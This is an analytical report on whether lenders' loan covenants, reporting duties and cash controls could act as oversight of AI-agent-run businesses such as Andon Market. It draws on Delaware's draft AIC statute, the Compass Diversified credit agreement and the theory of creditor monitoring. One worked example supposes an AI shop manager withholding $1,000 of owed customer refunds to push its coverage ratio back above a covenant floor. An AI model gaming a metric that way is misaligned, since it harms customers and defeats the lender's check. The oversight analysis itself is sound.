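# Loan covenants and creditor monitoring as private oversight of autonomous AI businesses

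## AI-run businesses and who can hold them to account

In an autonomous AI business, AI agents make the ordinary decisions about buying, pricing, hiring and paying without a person approving each one. An AI agent is software that acts toward a goal, for instance by placing orders or moving money. Such businesses opened to the public in 2026, and a few agents have already borrowed money.

Lenders have long supervised human-run companies through loan covenants, which are a borrower's promises to do something, avoid something or stay within a financial limit. Breaking a covenant gives the lender new rights. It is much less clear whether covenants would restrain a company run by software, or whether they would help people who neither own the business nor lend to it but could be harmed by it.

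The word "autonomous" describes how a business makes its decisions, not who owns it, but ownership matters a good deal to anyone with a claim against the business. In a human-owned firm run by agents, people or ordinary companies own the business and can add money, change the software or close it down. An entity with no human member is a registered company with a name and assets that a court can reach, but it has no owner who can do these things. An agent with no traceable owner is not even a registered company. It might hold a cryptocurrency wallet and rent computing power, and a person it cheated would not know whom to sue. The two best-known cases of 2026 both have identifiable people behind them.

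### Andon Market and Manfred

Andon Market is a small shop in San Francisco. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, run Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI systems behave in the real world. Backlund told ABC News, in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, that the pair signed the lease and then explained the instructions to an AI agent named Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. The agent posted jobs, interviewed applicants, hired staff, chose the stock and set the prices.

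Luna made mistakes early. KTVU reported muddled staff schedules and large unnecessary orders, and Bloomberg covered one such order in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders correctly thought unlikely. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported in September that the shop was making losses, though its employees were content. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relayed a visit by the news site SFGATE, described it as "losing money fast". The shop was still trading in November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

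According to Luna's account in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's blog, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to "the Board" when it meets a broken tool, a missing capability or a strategic doubt. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna described this board as advisers at Andon Labs and claimed to "own and operate" the shop. The ownership claim should not be taken literally, because the founders signed the lease and Andon Labs formally employs the staff, as Fortune (2026) reported.

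According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written when it moved in August to dismiss a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Market therefore meets the definition for everyday decisions, but people reviewed at least one of the more serious ones before it took effect.

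A café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona has done no better commercially. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the fees for running the AI model match or exceed revenue. Neither business could currently pay interest out of profits, so they offer limited evidence about lending, but they show that an agent can already hold a budget, sign up suppliers and manage people.

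According to JBizNews, ClawBank, which builds financial services for AI agents, announced on May 1, 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed Aineko LLC in Ohio without being directly instructed to, and had obtained a federal employer identification number. Claw Times adds that Manfred filed the tax form through the government's online portal, opened a federally insured bank account and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, told CoinDesk that, to the company's knowledge, this was the first time an agent had started and completed the formation of its own corporation.

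All of this comes from ClawBank, which has an interest in the story. The paperwork is plausible, but the claim that no human prompted any step deserves more caution, since only ClawBank was in a position to know. Forming a company through an agent is now an ordinary product. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, the financial firm Meow invites customers to paste a line into a chatbot, which then handles the incorporation and the bank application, though in that case a human asks for the company. For a creditor of Aineko, the useful facts would be who its legal member is and what that member has promised to pay, neither of which depends on whether the agent filed the forms on its own initiative.

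### Legal forms for a company without human managers

The oldest proposal comes from Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, who has argued since 2014 that existing American statutes on limited liability companies (LLCs) allow a company with no members. A person forms an LLC and writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs its internal affairs, committing the company to act as software directs. The person then puts assets into the company and withdraws as its member. This leaves a legal person that can own property and make contracts, controlled by software and without any members. The withdrawal is the weak step, because many LLC statutes dissolve a company that stays without members for a set period, and it is doubtful that an operating agreement can override that rule.

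Delaware is the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, Government Technology reported. But *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) opens with Nay's earlier argument that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an agent from operating a company with no human in charge. The two statements are compatible, since starting a company and operating one are separate acts, but the zero-member LLC, while perhaps possible, remains untested.

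*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) instead proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, with identifiable human owners and AI managers. The owner gives a secure digital certificate to a top-level AI manager, which can pass narrower permissions to other agents. The company's contracts, loan applications, asset sales and other acts have legal effect only if they carry the certificate. This arrangement is meant to establish both "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a responsible human, and "thick" identity, which separates one AI actor from another so that a penalty falls on the one that did the harm.

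The argument for thick identity rests on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. Whatever its goals, an agent needs money and, above all, compute, the processing power it runs on. If a registered company holds those resources, a court can take them away. An agent that wants to keep them therefore has a reason to avoid lawsuits, delegate carefully and keep out agents with different aims, even if it doesn't care about the law for its own sake. Companies that manage this badly run out of money and disappear.

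The thesis does require an agent with fairly stable goals that plans around future penalties, and Luna's lapse over its own lateness policy is a small reason to doubt that current systems meet this requirement. The thesis also has less force for a company with little to lose. Lawyers call a business judgment-proof when its assets are too few to pay for the harm it causes, and the threat of losing those assets does little to deter it.

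Argentina's government sent a bill for "Automated Companies" to its Congress on May 29, 2026. Under Article 14, such a company would have to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable, with its own assets, for harm its agents cause. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and his co-authors welcome that liability rule but object that the bill lacks a registry of agents, digital keys and disclosure of the real owners. Without these, a victim might have a good claim but be unable to tell which company's agent was responsible. Arbel and his co-authors are arguing for their own design, but their objection seems right. It also matters to lenders, who need to know which agents act for a borrower to understand what they are lending to.

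Delaware's proposal is the most detailed. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), drafted in June, would create an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) inside a supervised trial, or "regulatory sandbox". An AIC would have exactly one member, a person or a Delaware entity, and an AI agent as its manager. It would dissolve if it had no member, which rules out Bayern's design. The member would not be liable for the company's debts merely because it is the member. It also would not be liable for the company's acts merely because the AIC was its instrument or agent, provided the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time. The member would lose the protection if it used the company for fraud or willful lawbreaking, or let the company do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

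Adequate capital means that the company can continue as a going concern, has enough capital for its line of business and can pay its debts as they fall due. It must also pass two numerical tests. If M is a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets, then:

- total assets must exceed total liabilities, including contingent ones, plus M;
- cash and cash equivalents must be at least M.

These resemble the financial limits in a loan agreement, and they interact awkwardly with lending. The draft excludes from "cash" any bank balance that the company has pledged as collateral. Suppose M is $50,000 and an AIC keeps $60,000 in its only account, so it passes the cash test. If it then pledges that account to a lender, its countable cash drops to zero and it fails the test, even though it has spent nothing. The member must add money to restore the company's capital, and loses part of the liability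 protection in the meantime.

The Delaware General Assembly draft gives creditors two powers of their own. They may enforce the member's duty to contribute capital, and they may ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to dissolve an AIC for cause, which includes inadequate capital, acting outside the stated purpose and unlawful activity. In principle, a lender could seek to dissolve a company that was breaking the law even if it was paying every installment on time. The draft does not define "creditor", so an injured person with a claim might also be able to ask the court for dissolution.

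The trial would let an AIC test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, not an individual, so a shop with walk-in customers like Andon Market would apparently not qualify. Tests must finish within 24 months, which largely rules out long loans. Records that participants give the state would be exempt from public disclosure, as Quinn points out, so a lender that wanted to see them would have to negotiate its own access.

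John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to take part. Critics dislike the shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called it excessively generous in comments to the Financial Times, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents on October 26 and warned of possible federal legislation. As of November 19, nobody had introduced the draft proposal in the General Assembly. Legislators expect to take it up in 2027, and it would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber to pass.

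### Fewer people to hold responsible

The usual checks on a company act on the people who run it. A board of directors can question a plan and dismiss the chief executive, and Delaware requires the directors of its corporations to be natural persons. An AIC would have a single member in place of a board. At Andon Market, the agent contacts its human advisers when it recognizes a difficulty, but this does little to catch difficulties it misses. The founders can monitor the business themselves, which is the purpose of their experiment. An owner who bought the software to save on management would have less reason to monitor it.

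A human manager who wrecks a firm or breaks the law also risks losing a salary, a reputation and the next job, and may owe damages personally or go to prison. An agent has no salary or savings to lose. Under the Delaware draft, if an AIC loses its manager, its member designates another agent within 30 days. The new agent might behave better, but the threat of replacement deters only an agent that takes it into account. With no manager to sue and a member shielded from liability, an injured person can recover only from the company's assets.

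Employees can also be a check on a business, because they sometimes refuse an order or report what they have seen. Andon Market still has shop attendants who could do this, but a company that sells code or trades online might have no employees. Software can leave a fuller record than people do. The Delaware draft would require the AI manager to document every action in a signed record, though someone would still have to read it.

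A lender could plausibly be the one to read an AI business's records. It has its own money at risk, it can refuse to pay out until it gets the records it wants, and it controls something the agent needs. Arbel and colleagues describe resources as a source of leverage for courts and regulators, but a loan contract could apply similar pressure sooner and without a lawsuit. However, a lender wants repayment, and a business can repay its loans while cheating its customers. Some businesses will also have no lender. Luna's $100,000, for example, came from the shop's owners.

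There are three views on whether loan terms could restrain an autonomous AI business, and whether lenders would use them to prevent harm to outsiders or only to get repaid. The first is that a lender that watches its borrower closely will catch much of the misconduct that also hurts other people. The second is that lenders act on threats to repayment and have little reason to act on anything else. The third is that lenders will protect outsiders only if the law makes harm to outsiders costly to lenders.

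## How a loan gives the lender control over a borrower

A lender's influence over a company comes from the loan agreement. The lender has no vote and ordinarily cannot give orders to the company's managers. In the agreement, the borrower makes promises, agrees to supply information, and accepts that after a breach the lender may stop lending, take cash or demand full repayment. Such an agreement could also protect people other than the lender, depending largely on what its terms measure and who checks them.

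Most loan agreements are private. A useful exception is the one between Compass Diversified, an American owner of consumer and industrial businesses, and a group of banks led by Bank of America. Compass must publish its important contracts because its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, and its *Form 8-K* (2026) reproduces the agreement as amended on August 6. The agreement has survived a serious breach, which began in May 2025 when Compass disclosed irregular accounts at Lugano, its jewelry subsidiary. An AI-run shop would sign a much shorter agreement, but it could include most of the same terms.

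### What the borrower promises

Affirmative covenants require the borrower to do certain things, and negative covenants forbid others. The law professor Tung explains in *Do Lenders Still Monitor?* (2021) that a typical borrower promises to buy insurance and obey the law, and accepts limits on new borrowing, dividends and major asset sales. Lenders want these limits because they receive at most their interest and principal, while the owners keep any further profit. Owners can therefore gain from risks that lenders would rather avoid.

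Compass also promises not to let its subsidiaries enter a substantially different line of business. Such a promise could be valuable in a loan to an AI-run company. If an agent that was supposed to sell books began trading cryptocurrency, the company would be in breach even if the trades made money.

The promise to obey the law looks like the one most likely to help outsiders, but it is often narrower than it sounds. Compass Diversified's version excuses any violation that "could not reasonably be expected to have a Material Adverse Effect". Lawyers generally use that phrase for serious damage to the borrower's business or finances, or to its ability to repay. A company could overcharge a few hundred customers by small amounts, break consumer law, and still keep this promise to its banks. (Environmental promises often have their own wording.)

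Financial covenants set numerical limits. A common one caps the leverage ratio, which is debt divided by yearly earnings. Compass's total debt may not exceed 5.75 times earnings at the end of September 2026, and that limit falls in steps to 4.50 by the end of 2027. Another common one sets a minimum for coverage, which is the money available for fixed payments such as interest, divided by those payments.

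Covenants also differ in when they apply. A maintenance covenant applies at regular intervals, usually every quarter, whatever the borrower has been doing. An incurrence covenant applies only when the borrower takes a particular step. Under the Compass Diversified agreement, for example, the company may pay its owners more than $10 million in a quarter only if its leverage is no higher than 4.50. If its leverage in September 2026 is 5.0, it meets the maintenance limit of 5.75 but may not make the larger payment.

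A company whose sales slowly collapse can breach a maintenance covenant without doing anything new. It would not breach an incurrence covenant until it tried to borrow more, pay a dividend or take some other listed step. Some agreements use a "springing" covenant, which applies only under certain conditions. One such covenant, in an agreement on the company-filings site CapEdge, requires coverage of at least 1.0, but only during a "Covenant Trigger Period". These periods commonly start when the borrower has drawn most of its credit or is short of cash.

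Tung reports that "cov-lite" loans, which have no maintenance covenants, grew from under 5 percent of the market for riskier corporate loans to about 85 percent during the 2010s. He thinks the figure overstates the change, because these borrowers usually also have a bank credit line that keeps the traditional tests. Hwang, Nili and McClane are more worried. In *The Lost Promise of Private Ordering* (2024), they collected 7,638 loan agreements from 2011 to 2021 and found that governance covenants, such as those giving lenders a way to engage with the board, were disappearing too. Lenders evidently don't always insist on the control a contract could give them.

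Representations are statements of fact by the borrower, for instance that its accounts are accurate or that no important lawsuit is pending. Compass repeats them each time it asks for money, and if one is materially false, Compass is in default with no grace period. A lender to an AI-run business could require a representation about which agents act for the company and who can change their instructions.

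### How the lender finds out

The basic monitoring document is the compliance certificate, in which a senior officer calculates the ratios and states whether the borrower has kept its promises. At Compass, the chief executive, finance chief, treasurer or controller must sign one for each quarter. The company has 45 days after most month-ends to deliver its accounts and 90 days after year-end to deliver audited ones. A problem that begins in early July might therefore not appear in a certificate until mid-November, though the lender could spot it sooner in the July accounts, due in mid-September.

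Between these dates, a reporting trigger requires the borrower to tell the lender when an event occurs or a number crosses a threshold. Under the Compass Diversified agreement, the company must promptly report any default, and any lawsuit or investigation that could seriously damage it. It must also send a 13-week cash forecast every two weeks and explain any line where the previous week's result was off by more than 10 percent and more than $100,000.

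Lenders can also monitor a borrower directly. Compass normally pays for one inspection a year, but during a default the banks' representatives may arrive without notice during business hours. The banks' lawyers have hired FTI Consulting "to monitor the Borrower's financial and operational performance", and Compass must give FTI reasonable access to its records and officers. Many banks also require a borrower to keep its accounts with them, and Tung points out that this lets them watch its cash in real time.

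These are substantial rights, but nobody has to use them. Bank of America, as agent for the other lenders, has no duty to them under the agreement to check "the performance or observance of any of the covenants". It can treat itself as unaware of a default until someone notifies it in writing.

The Lugano affair shows how much lenders rely on the borrower's own figures. Bloomberg Government's *Compass Diversified Completes Restatement of Financials* (2025) reported that the corrected accounts cut 2024 revenue by $410.2 million and 2023 revenue by $275.1 million. Compass had failed its covenant tests on the corrected figures. It formally notified its banks of possible defaults at the same time as it told the public. The banks may have had earlier suspicions, but they could not have detected the problem from the covenant ratios while the underlying numbers were wrong.

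### Control over cash

The quickest sanction is usually the draw stop, the lender's right to refuse further money. It matters most for a revolving credit line, where the borrower can draw, repay and draw again up to a limit, and has little effect on a borrower that has already drawn the full loan. Compass can draw only if its representations are still true, no default exists and it would meet its financial covenants after receiving the money. In agreements like this one, a "default" usually includes a breach still within its grace period, so the lender can refuse further money before it can demand repayment.

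A lender needs some power over the borrower's bank account to control money the borrower already has. Under a control agreement, the bank holding the account promises to follow the lender's instructions. The borrower can often use the account freely until the lender sends a notice, but a stricter arrangement sends all receipts to an account the borrower cannot withdraw from. Compass must keep its accounts with its lenders and supply any control agreements Bank of America requires. For an online shop, the lender could have the payment processor send card receipts directly to a controlled account. Under the Delaware draft, however, a pledged account would not count toward the cash the company must hold.

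A cash sweep takes some or all of the borrower's spare cash as early repayment. Many sweeps happen once a year, but worried lenders can make them much more frequent. Compass Diversified's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes a weekly sweep of all cash above $10 million. The money went toward the revolving loan, and Compass could ask to borrow it again, subject to a new limit, so in effect it had to go back to its banks for cash it would otherwise have kept.

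A cash sweep can hurt people outside the loan. NISTA's *Navigating the risks of PFI project distress* (2024) is British government guidance on public facilities, such as schools and hospitals, that private companies finance and run. It warns that services may suffer after a termination notice if service providers go unpaid "because lenders have swept the cash".

Some agreements also adjust the interest rate automatically. Compass pays between 1.50 and 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate on its main loans, depending on its leverage. If it delivers a certificate late, the lenders can apply the highest rate until the certificate arrives.

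### Taking the assets or the business

A security interest is a claim on named assets that puts the secured lender ahead of other creditors when those assets are sold. Compass has pledged its shares in the companies it owns, along with most of its other property. If the lenders enforce their claim, the proceeds pay their expenses and fees first, then interest, then principal and some related debts. Only what remains goes back to Compass, and a customer with an unpaid claim might be able to collect from that.

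Acceleration makes the whole loan due immediately. It requires an "event of default", which is a breach that has outlasted any grace period. Compass Diversified has no grace period for missed principal payments, three days for interest, five days for late accounts and 30 days for most other promises, including the promise to obey the law. Breaking a negative or financial covenant is an event of default immediately. Lenders holding a majority of the debt can then have Bank of America call in the loan. Defaulting on another large debt can also be an event of default under this loan, so a problem with one creditor can quickly lead to problems with all of them.

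Few borrowers can repay everything on demand, so the lender may turn to the assets securing the loan. One option is receivership, in which an outsider takes charge of the assets, collects their income and may sell them. In the United States a lender usually asks a court to appoint the receiver, while in England it can often appoint one itself under the security document. The receiver replaces the people or software controlling the assets, but its main task is to recover money.

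Step-in rights let a lender keep the business running under someone else. They are common in project finance, where lenders fund a single project such as a wind farm and expect repayment from its income. The project's most valuable asset may be a long contract to sell electricity, which would be worthless as security if the customer could cancel it as soon as the project company got into trouble. The lender therefore signs a direct agreement with that customer. Osborne Clarke's *Direct agreements and step-in rights in the Netherlands* (2026) explains that lenders expect some influence over outside contracts when the value of their security depends on those contracts. Slides from the law firm Hunton add that a direct agreement makes the project easier to sell, because the lender can transfer the key contracts to a new company.

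GCA's *Lender's Direct Agreement* (2024), a British government model form for electricity purchases, sets out the steps:

- The customer must give the lender's representative 90 days' notice before canceling the contract or trying to wind up the supplier.
- During that time the representative can install a substitute on five days' notice. The substitute may be a lender, a receiver or another company with the skills and money to do the work.
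- The substitute shares responsibility for the supplier's obligations from that date, and it alone deals with the customer.
- It can leave on five days' notice, although it still owes whatever fell due while it was in charge. Alternatively, the lender can have the contract transferred permanently to a new operator.

In practice, stepping in is unattractive. According to NISTA, lenders that step in may have to put in new money to fix the project's problems. Public authorities, which often also have step-in rights, are reluctant to use them because they would inherit the project company's unpaid bills. Taking control can also make a lender legally responsible for what the business does.

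For an AI-run shop, the contracts a lender would want to preserve include those with the payment processor and the compute provider, which supplies the computing or model access the agent runs on. A lender with step-in rights might replace the agent with a human manager or a different agent. To do so, it would need the shop's passwords and data, which a template for electricity contracts need not cover.

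### What usually follows a breach

Lenders seldom accelerate a loan as their first response to a breach. They can waive the breach, giving up the right to act on it, or forbear, postponing action while they learn more. They can also amend the agreement, usually in exchange for a concession from the borrower.

Compass went through most of these stages. On May 22, 2025, about two weeks after the company disclosed the problem at Lugano, its lenders agreed to hold off until July 25. They would keep lending, but only up to $40 million, with another $10 million at their discretion. As Compass Diversified reported, they also imposed the weekly sweep, limited the fees paid to the company's outside manager, required more reports, banned certain acquisitions and sales, and capped new investment in Lugano at $5 million.

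In July the lenders extended the forbearance to October 24 and raised the borrowing limit to $60 million, according to SGB Online's *Compass Diversified Agrees to Extended Forbearance with Lender Group*. More short extensions followed, including one to December 19 in Law Insider's *Fifth Forbearance Agreement*. On that day Compass Diversified (2025) announced an amendment that restored its full $100 million credit line and loosened its covenants.

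The August 2026 amendment then gave Compass until January 2028 to repay. In return, Compass accepted a smaller credit line of $54 million and a final leverage ceiling of 4.50, down from 5.00. It will owe a $4 million fee if it hasn't repaid its term loans by the end of 2026. Compass also released the banks from any claims it might have against them. The banks never called in the loan.

This pattern is typical, at least for public companies. Tung cites a study of 500 firms that had violated a financial covenant for the first time. Lenders waived the violation without further action in 63 percent of cases. They reduced the available credit in 24 percent, raised the interest rate in 15 percent and required more collateral in 7 percent, sometimes combining these measures. In a survey from the 1990s, more than 90 percent of large lenders said they had a low or zero probability of terminating the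 agreement and demanding immediate repayment.

One reason is that many breaches are false alarms. Lenders have traditionally set covenants tight to get a warning well before a missed payment, so a healthy company can breach them after one poor quarter. Tung describes covenants as tripwires because a breach leads the lender to examine the company and decide whether to do more.

Enforcement is also expensive. A working business is usually worth more than its assets sold separately, and a borrower facing acceleration may file for bankruptcy, which halts most collection. A lender can often do better by using the threat of enforcement to obtain a fee, a higher rate or tighter terms. Negotiation is harder when many lenders share a loan, so in many deals only the banks, not the investment funds lending alongside them, can waive or renegotiate the financial covenants.

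This evidence may not apply well to a small AI-run business. Eight banks had good reason to spend months negotiating with Compass, but a lender with $50,000 at stake might not pay a lawyer to negotiate, and could instead apply a standard response or write off the loan.

The Compass case also shows that lenders tend to ask for terms that protect their own money. Lugano accused its former chief executive of misrepresenting investment deals to wealthy clients and of stealing from the business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Compass-Backed Lugano Files for Bankruptcy After Ex-CEO Sued* (2025). The May 2025 terms that Compass disclosed protected the banks' money but did not provide for those clients. The cap on investment in Lugano may even have left less for the clients to recover. The amended agreement now exempts Lugano from the promise to obey the law. This has a reasonable explanation, since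 Lugano had gone into bankruptcy and the banks had no use for another default there, but it is hard to see the promise as protection for Lugano's clients.

### A loan to an AI-run shop

Suppose a lender makes a loan to an online shop run by an AI agent and adds a small credit line for buying stock. Each month the lender calculates the shop's debt service coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = cash available for debt service ÷ debt service

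Cash available for debt service is what the shop has left from its sales after paying refunds, suppliers, taxes and other running costs. Debt service is the interest and principal due that month. The agreement requires the available cash to be at least 1.25 times the debt service. Law Insider's *Fixed Charge Coverage Covenant*, a collection of clauses from real agreements, includes the same minimum.

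In a normal month the shop has $15,000 available and owes $10,000, so its ratio is 1.5. After it pays what it owes, it has $5,000 left. The lender sweeps half as early repayment, and the shop keeps the other $2,500.

Then the available cash falls to $12,000. The shop can still pay the $10,000, but its ratio is now 1.2, which breaches the covenant. The lender refuses to let the shop draw more of the loan and sweeps the whole $2,000 excess. It receives $12,000 that month, only $500 less than before, while the amount the shop keeps falls from $2,500 to nothing. The breach gives the lender this power while the shop still has $2,000 more than it needs to make its payment.

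The lender's response depends on the cause. If sales always dip in that month, the lender might waive the breach. If the agent has bought stock that nobody wants, the lender might charge a fee, lower the floor to 1.15 for six months and ask for weekly reports. If cash falls below $10,000 and the shop misses a payment, the lender could accelerate the loan and take the bank account and stock.

The result depends heavily on the testing period. If the shop's cash is $15,000, $15,000 and $12,000 over three months, the average is $14,000 and the ratio is 1.4, so a quarterly test would show no breach. Monthly tests give earlier warnings but more false alarms. *The Lucrative AI Debt Market* (2025), an article from the law firm Sidley, advises lenders to allow for volatile revenue when they set financial covenants for AI companies. The same advice seems sensible for a new shop with an AI manager.

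So far, every test concerns money. The lender could add terms about conduct, such as these hypothetical ones:

- The shop must tell the lender within two days if customers dispute the charge on more than 1 percent of a month's orders, and drawing stops until the lender has looked into it.
- The shop may not change the AI model that runs it without the lender's consent.
- A person must approve any purchase above $3,000.

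The spending cap might have caught the large unnecessary orders at Andon Market. The model term addresses a risk that human-run companies don't have in quite the same form, because a software change could alter every decision in the business overnight without immediately affecting its accounts. The table shows which terms would reveal harm to a customer.

| Term | What it measures | Who checks | What the lender can do, and how fast | Would it reveal harm to a customer? |
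|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage floor | Cash against debt payments | Lender, from the shop's accounts | Stop drawing and sweep all spare cash after the monthly test | Only if the harm costs the shop money |
| Limits on debt and payouts | New loans and payments to owners | Lender, from accounts and bank records | Declare a default at once | No |
| Promise to obey the law | Serious violations | Mainly the shop itself | Declare a default after about 30 days | Only if the violation threatens the business |
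| Representations and certificates | Truth of the shop's statements | The person who signs; the lender if it inspects | Stop drawing; declare a default if a statement is materially false | Only if the statements cover customers |
| Controlled account | Money in and out | Bank, daily | Redirect the cash within days | Partly, through refunds and reversed charges |
| Cash sweep | Spare cash | Bank or lender, monthly | Take early repayment | No |
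| Refund-dispute trigger | Share of orders in dispute | Payment processor | Stop drawing within days | Yes, if enough customers complain |
| Model-change term | Which model runs the shop | The shop; perhaps the compute provider | Refuse consent before the change | No, though it warns that behavior may change |
| Spending cap | Size of each purchase | Bank or card issuer | Block the payment immediately | No |
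| Acceleration, receivership, step-in | Nothing; they follow a default | Lender | Demand repayment or replace the manager, over days to months | No |

The coverage floor could even reward the shop for mistreating customers. Suppose that in the bad month the agent refuses $1,000 of refunds that the shop owes. The shop's available cash rises from $12,000 to $13,000 and its ratio from 1.2 to 1.3. The shop is no longer in breach, so it can draw on the loan again and keep half of its $3,000 excess. An agent that treats the ratio as a target could do this without intending to deceive the lender, if it finds that refunds are the easiest cost to cut.

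The refund-dispute trigger is meant to catch this, but it depends on customers complaining. If the shop has 1,000 orders a month and refuses 40 refunds of $25 each, and a quarter of those customers dispute the charge, there are 10 disputes. That is exactly 1 percent of orders, so the shop has nothing to report. A lower threshold would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms. It would still miss cases where customers never realize the shop has cheated them, and harm to people who were never customers.

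If the trigger does work, the lender decides how to respond and may grant a waiver. The shop's customers would have no right to object. Compass's August 2026 amendment reserves its benefits for the parties and a few people connected with the lenders, and the GCA form also bars outsiders from enforcing it. Customers would probably never learn of the waiver.

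## The case that lenders could oversee AI-run businesses

Economists and lawyers have argued since the 1980s that lenders make good supervisors of companies. They had human managers in mind and worried mainly about wasted money and poor management. Nobody seems to have proposed at length that lenders should oversee businesses run by AI agents. The case for it therefore combines an established theory about creditors with newer, untested claims about software.

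### Taking spare cash away from managers

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defines free cash flow as the cash a company has left after funding every project that is worth more than it costs. Shareholders would like to receive this money, but managers often prefer to keep it because a larger company gives them more power and usually higher pay.

Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold in the 1970s, but demand then fell and the industry needed to shrink. The ten largest companies still had $48.5 billion of cash flow in 1984. They kept spending heavily on exploration that earned less than the cost of capital, and they bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker.

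A company that promises to pay out its spare cash as dividends can cut them later. Debt is a stronger promise because creditors who aren't paid can take the company to bankruptcy court. If a company has $10 million of spare cash a year and owes its creditors $8 million of that, its managers can waste at most $2 million. To spend more, they must ask investors for money, and the investors can examine the plan first.

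Jensen is describing a company that borrows to buy back its own shares, so the borrowed money leaves the company at once. With an ordinary loan, by contrast, a shop that borrows $50,000 initially has $50,000 more to misspend, unless the lender releases the money in stages or pays the suppliers itself. Jensen also expects debt to matter less in fast-growing companies that have good projects and no spare cash, although these companies must return to investors often, which constrains them too. The AI-run shops of 2026 lose money, so they have no spare cash either. Having to ask for each new installment would probably constrain them more than having to repay earlier ones.

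### Moving control when performance worsens

Debt also affects who makes the decisions. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, consider an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor. The entrepreneur and investor can't write a contract that covers every future event, so they must settle in advance who will decide when something unexpected happens. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also gets private benefits, such as the satisfaction of running the business.

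Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, explains the model with a simple example. Let V be the money the project makes, B the entrepreneur's private benefit and θ the entrepreneur's share of the money. Then:

- the entrepreneur wants to maximize B + θV;
- the investor wants to maximize (1 − θ)V;
- the best outcome for the two of them together maximizes B + V.

Suppose the entrepreneur has a 10 percent share of the project, the investor has the rest, and the entrepreneur would also get a private benefit worth $100 from keeping it going. If continuing would lose $200, the pair would do better to close the project. The investor would close it, but the entrepreneur would carry on because their share of the loss is only $20. If continuing would lose only $80, the pair would do better to carry on, but the investor would close the project to avoid losing $72. The investor should therefore have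 control when the money at stake is large compared with the private benefit, and the entrepreneur should have it otherwise.

A loan with covenants works roughly this way, because the lender gains power only after a breach. Hart notes that this pattern fits the theory but doesn't follow from it, since a start-up might outgrow its founder, and then the investor should take over in good times. He suggests that contracts rarely allow this because founders would work less hard if they could lose their jobs by succeeding. That reason may not apply to an AI agent, so a loan to an AI-run business could perhaps also give the lender a say during rapid growth, such as whenever monthly spending doubles.

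Baird and Rasmussen (2006) show in *Private debt and the missing lever of corporate governance* how much power a covenant breach can give lenders. Krispy Kreme, the American doughnut chain, was a stock-market favorite in 2003. Doubts then arose about its accounting, and it breached several loan covenants by failing to deliver its third-quarter accounts. The company needed waivers from its banks, and the banks' conditions included firing the chief executive, who had been there for more than 25 years, and hiring a turnaround specialist. The change happened without a shareholder vote or an attempted hostile takeover.

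Baird and Rasmussen argue that lenders use such powers even when a company is far from insolvent and still paying its debts. Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge* summarizes a larger study that reached a similar conclusion. Baird and Rasmussen also reject the common fear that senior lenders will routinely destroy good businesses by selling off their assets, arguing that lenders usually have other options. Replacing the agent at an AI-run business would be the equivalent of firing the chief executive. It might be easier than removing the chief executive was at Krispy Kreme, since the agent has no allies on a board.

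### One lender watching on behalf of many

A lender can use these powers well only if it knows what is happening inside the company, and finding out costs money. The economist Douglas Diamond published a model of this problem in 1984, and his *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (1996) gives a simplified version.

A borrower needs $1 million, and 10,000 savers have $100 each. The borrower's project will bring in $1.4 million with a probability of 80 percent and $1 million with a probability of 20 percent, but only the borrower will see which. Monitoring the borrower costs $200. If every saver did it, they would spend $2 million, twice the size of the loan.

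Without monitoring, the savers can only demand a fixed payment and shut the business down if they don't receive it. Diamond assumes that a shutdown destroys everything. The savers want an average return of 5 percent and will be paid only 80 percent of the time, so they must demand $1,312,500. In the other 20 percent of cases they destroy $1 million, an average loss of $200,000, because they can't tell a borrower who can't pay from one who is hiding money. A lender that spent $200 once on monitoring would avoid the whole loss, because it would know when to accept $1 million and when to insist on more.

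The savers could therefore put their money in a bank and let the bank do the monitoring. They would then need some assurance about the bank, which could also lie about what it had received. Diamond's solution is for the bank to owe its depositors a fixed amount and to spread their money over many loans, so that a few bad borrowers seldom prevent it from paying. This arrangement has a cost too. If K is the cost of monitoring once, D the cost of keeping the bank honest, S the saving from monitoring and m the number of savers, using a bank is worthwhile when:

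K + D ≤ the smaller of S and m × K

In the example, D could be as high as $199,800 and the savers would still gain.

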